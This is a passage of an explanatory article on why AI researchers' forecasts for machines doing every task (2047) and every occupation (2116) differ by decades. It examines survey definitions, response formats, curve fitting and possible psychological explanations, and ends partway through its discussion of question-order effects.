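# Defining human-level AI by tasks or by occupations, and how the choice changes forecasts

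## What do task-based and occupation-based definitions say?

Researchers define human-level artificial intelligence either as machines that can do every work task or as machines that can do every occupation. Forecasts for the two differ by decades, even though the definitions sound nearly equivalent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in October 2023 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

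A median date is the year by which a forecast gives the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. Both dates come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), part of a series that the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. Its 2,778 respondents had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey split them at random among several topics, and the analysis uses 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

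### Tasks and occupations

A task is a piece of work with an identifiable output, such as drafting a contract. An occupation is a recognised kind of job, such as surgeon, which people usually describe as a bundle of tasks and responsibilities. O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a standard source for these descriptions. This free database, which the US Department of Labor sponsors, covers more than 900 occupations and includes over 19,000 task statements.

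Truck driving is one of four occupations named in the ESPAI's questions. O*NET's profile for *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* lists 29 tasks, 21 "core" and eight "supplemental". Only three are driving: hauling the load, manoeuvring into loading positions and going to weigh stations. Drivers also couple trailers, crank landing gear up and down, keep logs of their hours, change tires at the roadside, collect payment and, when the cargo is livestock, feed it. In O*NET's importance ratings, driving the truck scores 87 and checking the paperwork for the load scores 91. A self-driving truck would presumably take over most of a driver's hours, but it would do only a small part of the list.

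O*NET's task list for drivers leaves out part of the job. Under a separate heading for work context, 44% of respondents reported very high responsibility for the health and safety of others, and 56% said that a mistake they could not easily correct would usually be extremely serious. These responses describe what a driver is responsible for while doing the 29 tasks, and O*NET does not count them as further tasks. It is not strict about this boundary, though. Its 24 tasks for retail salespeople include wrapping gifts and balancing the cash drawer, but also watching for thefts, which has no obvious output on a day when nobody steals anything.

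Tasks have no natural size. O*NET groups its 19,000 task statements into about 2,000 detailed activities, then groups those into 325 intermediate activities and finally 41 general ones, such as operating vehicles or equipment. By the same logic, a whole occupation, such as being a truck driver, could count as one very large task.

### HLMI and FAOL

The task-based milestone in the ESPAI is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the full questionnaire for that round, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

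The occupation-based milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. AI Impacts then restated the condition: whichever occupation one picks, it must be possible to build machines that "carry out the task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people do. The restatement uses "task" to mean an entire occupation. The same wording appears in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and in the 2023 round, so a change of definition cannot explain any movement in the forecasts between rounds.

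Neither definition asks for a single system that can do everything. A different machine for each task, or for each occupation, would do.

Both definitions come with an instruction to ignore any aspect of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The only example given is being accepted as a jury member, since a machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still not be allowed on a jury. The scope of the exclusion is less clear. If a patient wants a human nurse, one respondent could treat that wish as an intrinsic human advantage, while another could treat it as part of what a nurse must provide.

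The other instruction is "Think feasibility, not adoption." Feasibility means that machines could do the work, and adoption means that people use them for it. Truck driving would count as fully automatable if machines could drive, load and repair trucks better and more cheaply than people, even if every haulage firm still employed drivers because the law required one in each cab.

A capability can exist long before it is deployed in products or measurably affects society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate these three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They point to the electrification of American factories, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first adoption. They doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once. On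 their account, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

The definition of "full automation of labor" (FAOL) covers machines that could be built, whether or not they are deployed. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. The mistake is understandable, since the term sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody works.

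### How other definitions differ

HLMI and FAOL are two points in a larger space. Definitions of human-level AI differ in at least six ways:

- the unit they count, such as tasks or occupations
- the threshold, meaning how much of the work machines must be able to do
- the human comparator, who might be a typical worker, the median one, one at the 90th percentile or the best in the world
- whether machines must also be cheaper
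- whether physical work counts
- whether the test is feasibility or adoption

The human standard that machines are compared against can vary even within one questionnaire. For its narrower milestones, AI Impacts asked when a machine would fold laundry as well as the median clothing-store employee, and when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL refer only to "human workers", so respondents have to decide whether a machine surgeon must beat an average surgeon or the best one.

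An older survey used the name HLMI for an easier standard based on occupations. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts about a machine that "can carry out most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person would. The machine need not cover every profession or outperform the typical human. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first ESPAI, explain that they based their own definition on this one but made it more demanding, so the older definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. The shared name still causes confusion. When Sarma and colleagues describe the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, they attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to the 2047 date, which belongs to the stricter definition.

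The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts neither tasks nor occupations, and it leaves open whether to measure "most" by hours, wages or the number of different jobs. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published that year are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

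Sarma and colleagues collect several more definitions. Ryan Greenblatt's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory, and produce a percentage score. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of which tasks it can do.

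| Definition | Unit | Threshold | Human comparator | Must be cheaper? | Physical work | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | Task | Every | "Human workers" | Yes | Included by "every" | Feasibility |
| FAOL, AI Impacts surveys | Occupation | All | "Human workers" | Yes | Included by "all" | Feasibility |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Occupation | Most | Typical human | No | Not stated | Feasibility, by "can" |
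| AGI, OpenAI charter | Economically valuable work | Most | "Humans" | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| TED-AI | Cognitive task | Virtually all | Best professionals | No | Excluded | Feasibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Cognitive domain | Ten core domains | Well-educated adult | No | Excluded | Feasibility |
| Transformative AI | Economy and society | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | None | No | Not stated | Adoption |

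Whether a definition says "most" or "all" probably matters more than the one-word difference suggests. Machines could meet a "most" definition while every surgeon was still irreplaceable, but they can't meet an "all" definition until they can do the hardest job. HLMI and FAOL are both "all" definitions, so a forecast for either is a forecast of when machines will master the task or occupation the respondent expects to take them longest.

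### What a median date measures

Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points on a cumulative probability curve, which shows, for every future year, the chance that a milestone has been reached by that year. Half the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach each one. The other half receive three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the chance that the milestone will have been reached by the end of each. The curve can never fall, because a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2050.

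Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average the curves year by year. The median date is the year in which the average crosses 50%. In the 2023 survey, the average curve for HLMI passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

So 2047 is not the year in which most researchers expect HLMI, and any given respondent, or even all of them, may not have named it. In an invented case with two respondents, one is certain that the milestone will come in 2060, and the other gives it no chance before 2100. The average of their curves reaches 50% in 2060, a date the second respondent considers impossible. A group's median date can hide much of the disagreement within it, and the ESPAI respondents disagree widely.

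### Why every task should mean every occupation

The survey's designers meant the occupation questions as another way to get the same forecast. AI Impacts titled that block of the questionnaire "HLMI via jobs". In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues listed the occupation question among three ways of eliciting HLMI predictions and called it "logically similar" to the direct question.

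The logic is short. Suppose that HLMI has arrived, so that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people.

1. Pick any occupation, say truck driver.
2. If the occupation is itself one complex task, then it falls under "every task", and machines already do it better and more cheaply.
3. If the occupation is a bundle of tasks, then each of the 29 items on the O*NET list falls under "every task". Machines beat drivers at all of them, and so at the job.
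4. Nothing in the argument depended on trucks. It works for any occupation, so all occupations are fully automatable, and FAOL has arrived too.

FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI. It could well come earlier, because HLMI also requires machines to do tasks that belong to no occupation. For example, one of the survey's milestones is writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, which nobody does for a living. The wording also slightly favors an earlier date for FAOL, because respondents gave dates for HLMI "existing", while FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built".

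The same point holds for probabilities. If HLMI implies FAOL, then every possible future in which HLMI has arrived by a given year is also one in which FAOL has arrived by that year. In symbols, for any year *t*,

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

A consistent forecaster's probability curve for occupations can never be below their curve for tasks, so it must reach 50% in the same year or sooner. In the survey, the curve for occupations is below the curve for tasks and reaches 50% later.

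Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Strictly, the inequality holds only when both probabilities rest on the same assumption.

The argument is weakest at step 3, which treats doing all of a job's tasks as doing the job. If a task must have an identifiable output, then a driver's responsibility for other people's safety may not be a task. The same may be true of noticing necessary work that is on nobody's list. Machines could then do every task while part of the occupation remained. Counting responsibility as a task repairs the argument by defining "task" more broadly, but it is disputed whether respondents read the word that broadly.

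Step 3 can also fail because of cost. Machines might do each of the 29 tasks more cheaply than a person hired for that task alone, yet the full set of machines might cost more than one driver, who does all the tasks for a single wage. Reading "task" broadly avoids this problem too, since running the whole delivery from depot to customer could count as a task, and HLMI would then require machines to do that more cheaply as well.

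For these reasons, Grace and colleagues write cautiously that achieving HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to "suggest being close". Even the weaker claim is hard to reconcile with a 69-year gap between the two. HLMI covers every task, including those of robotics engineers and AI researchers, so any part of an occupation still unautomated after HLMI would have to remain so for decades, even though machines were already better than people at the work of automating it.

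## How much later do AI researchers expect all occupations to be automatable?

In every published round of the ESPAI, researchers have predicted full automation of labor (FAOL) roughly 70 to 100 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The dates below are from Grace and colleagues' report of the 2023 results, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. A 10% date is the year by which the forecast probability of reaching the milestone is 10%.

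| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date, HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median date, FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between medians | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| 10% date, HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% date, FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap between 10% dates | 11 years | 21 years | 10 years |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

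The 2016 median for FAOL is sometimes given as 2138 and sometimes as 2136, probably because Grace and colleagues put the wait at 122 years in the text of their paper on that survey but round it to 120 in the abstract.

The newest of these answers are three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran another round in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", but a search in December 2026 found none published. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. A new round might well give earlier dates, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than AI experts had forecast.

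### Who answered, and which question they got

In 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, a random half of the total because another team was surveying the rest, and 738 (17%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected names from six publication venues for the 2023 round, found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and received 2,778 responses (15%).

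About 85% of the people who could have answered in 2023 did not, and they might hold different views. To limit this problem, the team offered $50 to a pilot group of about 1,000 authors and nothing to a second group of the same size. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, and the team then extended the offer to everyone. The invitation also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong opinions about AI risk would have less effect on who chose to respond.

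The team later used public data to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. Most of the demographic factors the team checked had no significant association with HLMI dates, but region did. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond than other invitees, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date for HLMI.

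Response bias cannot easily explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the survey randomly assigned people to questions about one or the other. Any group over-represented among people asked about tasks should have been equally over-represented among people asked about occupations. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few people could have skipped questions they disliked.

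Because each researcher was randomly assigned only one of the two questions, the inconsistency is between two groups that should hold similar views on average, not within any individual's answers. The survey cannot show how someone who saw both questions would have answered.

The gap appears among optimists and pessimists alike. In the 2016 round, researchers who had studied in Asia predicted HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, a gap of 74 years. Those who had studied in North America predicted HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169, a gap of 95 years. Both gaps are larger than the 44-year difference between the two regions' HLMI forecasts, which Grace and colleagues highlighted.

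### How far the dates move

The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the median for FAOL moved 28 years later. Over the next 14 months or so, the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL median moved 48 years earlier.

The second of these shifts was larger in years for FAOL than for HLMI, but similar in proportion. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of a little over a third. If researchers became more optimistic about AI in general in the year ChatGPT appeared, and reduced all their estimates by a similar proportion, the more distant date would move by more years.

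The same explanation fails for 2016 to 2022, when the two dates moved in opposite directions. Chance may partly explain the opposite movements, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

Grace and colleagues tested the shift between 2022 and 2023 statistically by comparing trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends, for the half of respondents who had named years. The HLMI answers were 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 17 years. The FAOL answers were 37.5 years shorter, with an interval of 13 to 62. Researchers did bring their FAOL forecasts forward, but the size of the shift is very uncertain.

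The four venues added in 2023 don't seem to be responsible. When Grace and colleagues compared authors who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not, the median dates differed by about six years for FAOL and about three months for HLMI.

The survey also provided a third way to forecast human-level AI, using questions that mentioned neither all tasks nor all occupations. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then extrapolated each person's estimated rate of progress linearly. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

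It is weak support for the earlier date, though. Grace and colleagues point out that machines could reach human level in most existing research areas while important tasks remained that no area covers. The straight-line projection also leaves out acceleration, which 60% of respondents said they had seen in their own field. Including it would shorten the projection further.

### Two ways of asking for a date

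AI Impacts collected each person's three points in one of two formats. Respondents gave years in the fixed-probabilities format and probabilities in the fixed-years format. Each person kept the same format for the whole survey.

The fixed-years format produced later dates in all three rounds, although the choice of format should make no difference, since a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years can say so in either. In 2023, the people who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

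The effect also appears outside the HLMI questions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, illustrates it with the question about retail salespeople. Of the respondents asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do that job, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. But when other respondents were asked for the probability that machines could do it by 2043, half answered 50% or less.

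Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts. In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues noted that the forecasting literature had documented the difference but had not established which format was better, and they averaged over both. Every headline date from the ESPAI therefore combines two differing sets of answers.

This is a large framing effect, given that the milestone stays the same, and it should lower confidence in the exact dates. Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a larger effect, multiplying the wait by almost four, from 24 years to 93, while switching formats doubles the wait for HLMI. The formats can't have produced the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts assigned them in equal numbers.

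### The answers before processing

A gap of 69 years between two fitted curves might be an artifact of the fitting. The raw answers rule that out as the main cause. Adamczewski tabulates them for 2023, and these are the medians:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
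| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap is there in both formats. The last row is the most striking, because the people asked about occupations had ten more years to work with and still gave a far lower probability. (The mismatch between 40 and 50 years began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

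The median respondent asked about tasks gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave FAOL only a 10% chance of arriving by 2063.

The gap is also smaller in the raw answers than in the headline figure. For a 50% chance, the raw medians are 50 years apart, compared with 69 years on the fitted curves.

The two sets of answers also overlap. Of the people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, at least 15% said 20 years or less, which is as early as the typical answer for HLMI. At least 15% said 200 years or more, compared with 50 years or more for HLMI.

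### From three numbers to one curve

To turn these answers into a median date, Grace and colleagues first removed answers that made no sense. In 2023, for example, they dropped 555 of about 17,800 answers to questions about timing because the probability of a milestone fell over time. When a question asked for a number of years and someone entered a figure such as "2033", they read it as a calendar year. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

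The FAOL date falls in the next century mostly because of people who gave long but finite waits. Very few people answered "never". In the raw answers, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, and it would have been at least a million if one person in a hundred had said "never".

Next comes the curve fitting. The gamma distribution has, at a time *t* years from now, the density

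f(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/θ) / (Γ(*k*) · θ^*k*).

Here *k* controls the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Let F(*t*) be the cumulative version, meaning the chance that the milestone has arrived by time *t*. For a respondent whose three answers pair the times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ with the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, the computer looks for the *k* and θ that make

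(*p*₁ − F(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − F(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − F(*t*₃))²

as small as possible. Averaging the fitted curves then gives the median date.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Adamczewski found that bad fits tend to match two of a respondent's answers and largely miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent put a 90% chance at 150 years, but the fitted curve put 99.98% there. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

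The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts does not depend on the gamma distribution. Adamczewski refitted the answers with a different measure of error, with other standard distributions and with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the average curve hardly changed. He also took the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. This made the forecast more concentrated, with less probability on very early and very late dates, but the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL stayed close to the published ones.

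### Why a date past 2100 is largely extrapolation

A harder problem is that many respondents were never asked about the years around 2116. Half the sample answered in the fixed-years format, where the longest time span for FAOL was 50 years, ending in 2073. Their average probability for that date was 25%. The rise from 25% to 50% for this group is therefore extrapolated, and its pace depends on the type of curve the analyst chose.

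Some answers contain almost no information about the date. At least 15% of the people in this format gave FAOL a 0% chance even within 50 years. Someone who answers 0% three times has said only that FAOL will come after 2073, if at all. Curves that start to rise in 2080 or in 2800 would both fit those answers perfectly.

The other half of the sample gives better support for the 2116 date, because these respondents named years themselves. Their median answers were 2093 for a 50% chance and 2123 for a 90% chance, so 2116 falls within the range they considered. The 2116 date combines their stated views with an extrapolation from the remaining respondents' answers.

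The HLMI forecast has no comparable problem. In the fixed-years format, the average probability was 35% at 20 years and 55% at 40 years, so the 50% point lies between two dates for which respondents gave probabilities.

Adamczewski's refits are somewhat reassuring because quite different types of curves gave similar results for FAOL. But all of them are smooth curves crossing the same gap in the data, so they could all be wrong. When he reran the original method with new code, he reproduced the 2047 date for HLMI exactly but got 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116. Six years is a small difference on a wait of about 90, but it suggests that the last digit of the FAOL date isn't meaningful.

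### Two camps on occupations

For FAOL, the average curve hides a split between people who are confident of opposite things.

Adamczewski used the fitted curves to plot the distribution of respondents' probabilities for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority give FAOL a very low chance, and the remaining answers are spread thinly across higher values. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Most respondents are close to certain that FAOL will have arrived by 2500, but a sizeable minority still give it a low probability. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they never split into two strong clusters.

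The humps arise from averaging very different answers. One respondent might expect a 10% chance of FAOL in 10 years, a 50% chance in 20 and a 90% chance in 35, while another might answer 100, 200 and 500 years for the same probabilities. These are the 15th and 85th percentiles of the actual answers to each question, so neither respondent would be an extreme outlier. The first would put the chance that machines can do every occupation by 2080 above 90% and the second would put it below 10%, for an average near 50%.

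The split also makes the average curve very flat, because once the first camp's curves have reached the top, the average can rise only as fast as the second camp's do. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives these dates:

| Chance of having arrived | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

How much later researchers expect FAOL therefore depends heavily on the probability level. The difference is ten years at the 10% level and more than seven centuries at the 80% level. The figure of 2843 is not reliable as a date, because it mostly reflects a minority who expect very long waits and the extrapolated tails of forecasts from people who were never asked about anything beyond 2073.

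A flat curve also helps explain why the FAOL date varies so much. The HLMI curve climbs by about two percentage points a year in the 16 years before its median date. The FAOL curve climbs by about half a point a year in the decades before its median date, and by far less afterwards. If a few percent of respondents switched camps, the HLMI date would shift by a year or two, but the FAOL date could shift by a decade or more.

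The published graphs make the disagreement among respondents easy to miss, because the narrow 95% confidence band around each average curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. The band is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

Some of this polarisation may come from how the survey asked the question. The fixed-years format pushes people towards later dates, so some respondents in the late cluster might have been in the early one if they had received the other format. Adamczewski accepts that a purist could describe expert opinion here as "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

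## Why do the two questions get such different answers?

Nobody knows for certain. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, write in their report on the 2023 round that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They think it may be a framing effect, that respondents may see less connection between tasks and occupations than the designers did, or that some other difference between the two sets of questions may matter more than it seems to.

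There are at least eight more specific explanations. Several could be true at once, so the table ranks them by how well they fit the published data.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People read "task" as something narrow and well specified | A job comes later than the main tasks within it | Moderate |
| Naming one of the last jobs to be automated makes people think of the hardest case | FAOL dates follow the dates for that job | Moderate, but nobody has isolated the effect |
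| The examples people see first shape their answers | Dates depend on the order of the questions | Mixed |
| Beliefs about distant dates are unstable | Large swings, in no consistent direction | Good for the swings, none for the direction |
| People asked about labor think of adoption | Jobs with slow adoption come last | Weak |
| Only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption | People expect such a disruption soon | Weak |
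| People resist picturing machines in charge | Jobs with power over others come last | Very weak |
| People read "task" as mental work only | Manual jobs come last | The data contradict it |

### What each group saw

The two groups had very different experiences before giving their dates. In the first question of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts gave the task group the definition of HLMI, told them to assume no major disruption to science, and asked for three numbers.

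The occupation group had more questions to answer before they reached FAOL. They first gave three numbers each for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next, they named an existing occupation that they expected to be "among the final ones to be fully automatable" and gave three numbers for that too. They then read the definition of FAOL and gave dates for it.

The wording differs too. The occupation block lacks the instruction about disruption, and it has an extra reminder to "consider feasibility, not adoption" just after the request to name a last occupation.

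### The gap opens before the question about all occupations

Because the occupation group dated individual jobs first, their answers show roughly where the two groups part ways. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues break the dates down by where respondents had been undergraduates. The figures are years from 2016 to a 50% chance:

| Milestone | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
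|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

HLMI covers every task that an AI researcher does, so on the designers' reading the job of AI researcher should be automatable no later than HLMI. Respondents who had studied in Asia instead placed it 79 years after HLMI, and those who had studied in North America placed it 50 years after. This delay accounts for the entire gap between HLMI and FAOL in the first group's forecasts and about half the gap in the second's.

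The 2016 samples were small, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the same pattern appeared in 2023 with eight times as many answers. The forecast dates for truck driver and retail salesperson were again earlier than the date for HLMI, and those for surgeon and AI researcher were later.

Using the word "occupation" in the question doesn't make every forecast later. A good explanation has to account for both the early dates for truck drivers and the very late ones for AI researchers, which is hard to do.

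### "Task" as something narrow

The explanation that does best on this test is that people think of a task as work with clear instructions and a clear end, and of an occupation as including a good deal of unspecified work. For example, an AI researcher has to decide which problems are worth a year of effort and notice when a result is too good to be true. Someone who doesn't count these as tasks can expect machines to do every task long before they can do the job.

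If that is how people think, they should expect a job to be automated later than even its central tasks. The 2023 survey allows a fairly direct comparison, because one of its 39 tasks was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study that would help to answer it, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human input. For many AI researchers that is most of the job. Yet respondents forecast that AI would be able to do this task before HLMI arrived, and that the job of AI researcher would be automated after it.

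The standard for the task was also easier to meet, so the two answers aren't directly comparable. The task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year, at any price, and the paper only had to be acceptable. For the occupation to count as automated, machines had to be better and cheaper than people. Grace and colleagues caution that the different question formats may have influenced the answers.

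The other occupations fit reasonably well. What a truck driver should achieve is easy to specify, at least on the road, and the forecast dates for truck driving are early. The same is true, a little less obviously, of selling in a shop.

Two results don't fit this explanation well. The first is that respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, slightly *later* than HLMI. This was another of the 39 tasks, and few tasks are better specified than proving a given statement, so even a narrow reading of "task" should include it. Some respondents may have left it out of HLMI because ordinary human workers don't solve such problems either. It seems at least as likely that people who think about "every task" don't try to think of the hardest ones.

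The second awkward result comes from a question that links the two milestones. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 282 people to suppose that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machines would become "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

A typical respondent therefore expected machines to go from doing every task to being vastly better at every profession in less than 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with a 69-year gap between HLMI and plain FAOL. If respondents believed that professions included a lot of work much harder than any task, they should have given far lower probabilities to such a fast transition. The comparison is not exact, because being vastly cheaper was enough to count as "vastly better", while FAOL requires machines to be both better and cheaper.

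The people who wrote this question don't seem to have thought the choice between "professions" and "tasks" mattered much. The wording in the questionnaire is "all professions", but Grace and colleagues describe it in their 2016 paper as a question about "all tasks".

Better evidence may exist on how respondents read the word "task". When AI Impacts developed the survey, its researchers asked test respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant, but the FAQ on the survey's methods includes no findings about "task". The 2022 questionnaire also had a box for comments on how people had interpreted the questions. Someone could count how many comments from the HLMI group mention a narrow idea of a task and how many mention a broad one.

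### Thinking of the hardest job

People in the task group can answer without picturing a particular task. People in the occupation group have to think of a specific job, because just before the FAOL question they are asked for one that will be among the last to be automated and when that will happen. If they say that novelists, for example, won't be automated for 150 years, they can't consistently give an earlier date for FAOL.

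Psychologists call this kind of change "unpacking". People tend to judge a possibility more likely when a description spells out particular ways it could come about. Support theory, a standard account of the effect, treats a probability judgement as a contest between two descriptions:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A. Let A be "machines can do every occupation by 2070" and B be "at least one occupation is still out of reach". If the two seem equally well supported, the answer is 50%. Suppose that naming a particular stubborn job then doubles the support for B. The answer falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, although the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

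Asking respondents to name a last occupation unpacks B but not A. Nobody asked the task group to name a task that machines might still fail at, so their version of B stayed vague. This would also explain the odd result about mathematics, because a respondent who sees a famous open problem has a hard case to think about, and most people who gave a date for HLMI probably had no such case in mind.

Examples can greatly change forecasts about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Some first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their own answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way.

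The result from Karger and colleagues makes a fourfold change in a forecast look less strange, but the parallel is imperfect. They changed both the examples and the answer format, so the examples may not explain the whole effect, and their participants were laypeople estimating a rare event. In the methods FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace calls the result "extreme and surprising" and says that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen it only once.

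The survey's own data fit the explanation too, though they don't prove it. The trimmed-mean comparison of the 2022 and 2023 answers by Grace and colleagues covers individual jobs as well:

| Question | Fall in the wait for a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13 to 62 |
| The respondent's own "last occupation" | 31.7 years | 5 to 59 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 9 to 35 |
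| HLMI | 12.5 years | 8 to 17 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0 to 12 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1 to 6 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −3 to 2 |

Forecasts for FAOL moved most closely with forecasts for the last occupation. We would expect this whether or not asking people for a last occupation affected their answers, because FAOL arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable. Anyone who changes their mind about one should change it about the other. The match suggests that people answered this part of the survey fairly coherently. We can't infer from it what they would have said about FAOL if nobody had asked them for a last occupation, and the intervals are wide enough to allow quite different patterns.

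The question about all professions is a little more informative. It did not first ask people to name the profession that would be automated last, and the implied wait after HLMI was much shorter. We would expect this if naming that profession leads people to forecast a longer wait. Part of the difference could also come from starting with HLMI, since people may expect machines that can do every task to speed up everything that follows.

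This explanation can't cover the whole gap, because AI researcher comes before the request in the questionnaire and its dates were already much later than those for HLMI. A respondent could have read ahead and gone back, but it's hard to believe that many did. The explanation could still account for the further wait from AI researcher to FAOL. In 2016 that wait was 45 years for respondents who had studied in North America and zero for those who had studied in Asia.

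### The examples people saw first

Each group may also have taken the examples it had just seen as typical. People who had just estimated when AI could fold laundry would take "every task" to mean more tasks like that, while people who had just estimated when AI could do a surgeon's job would think of other jobs like surgery.

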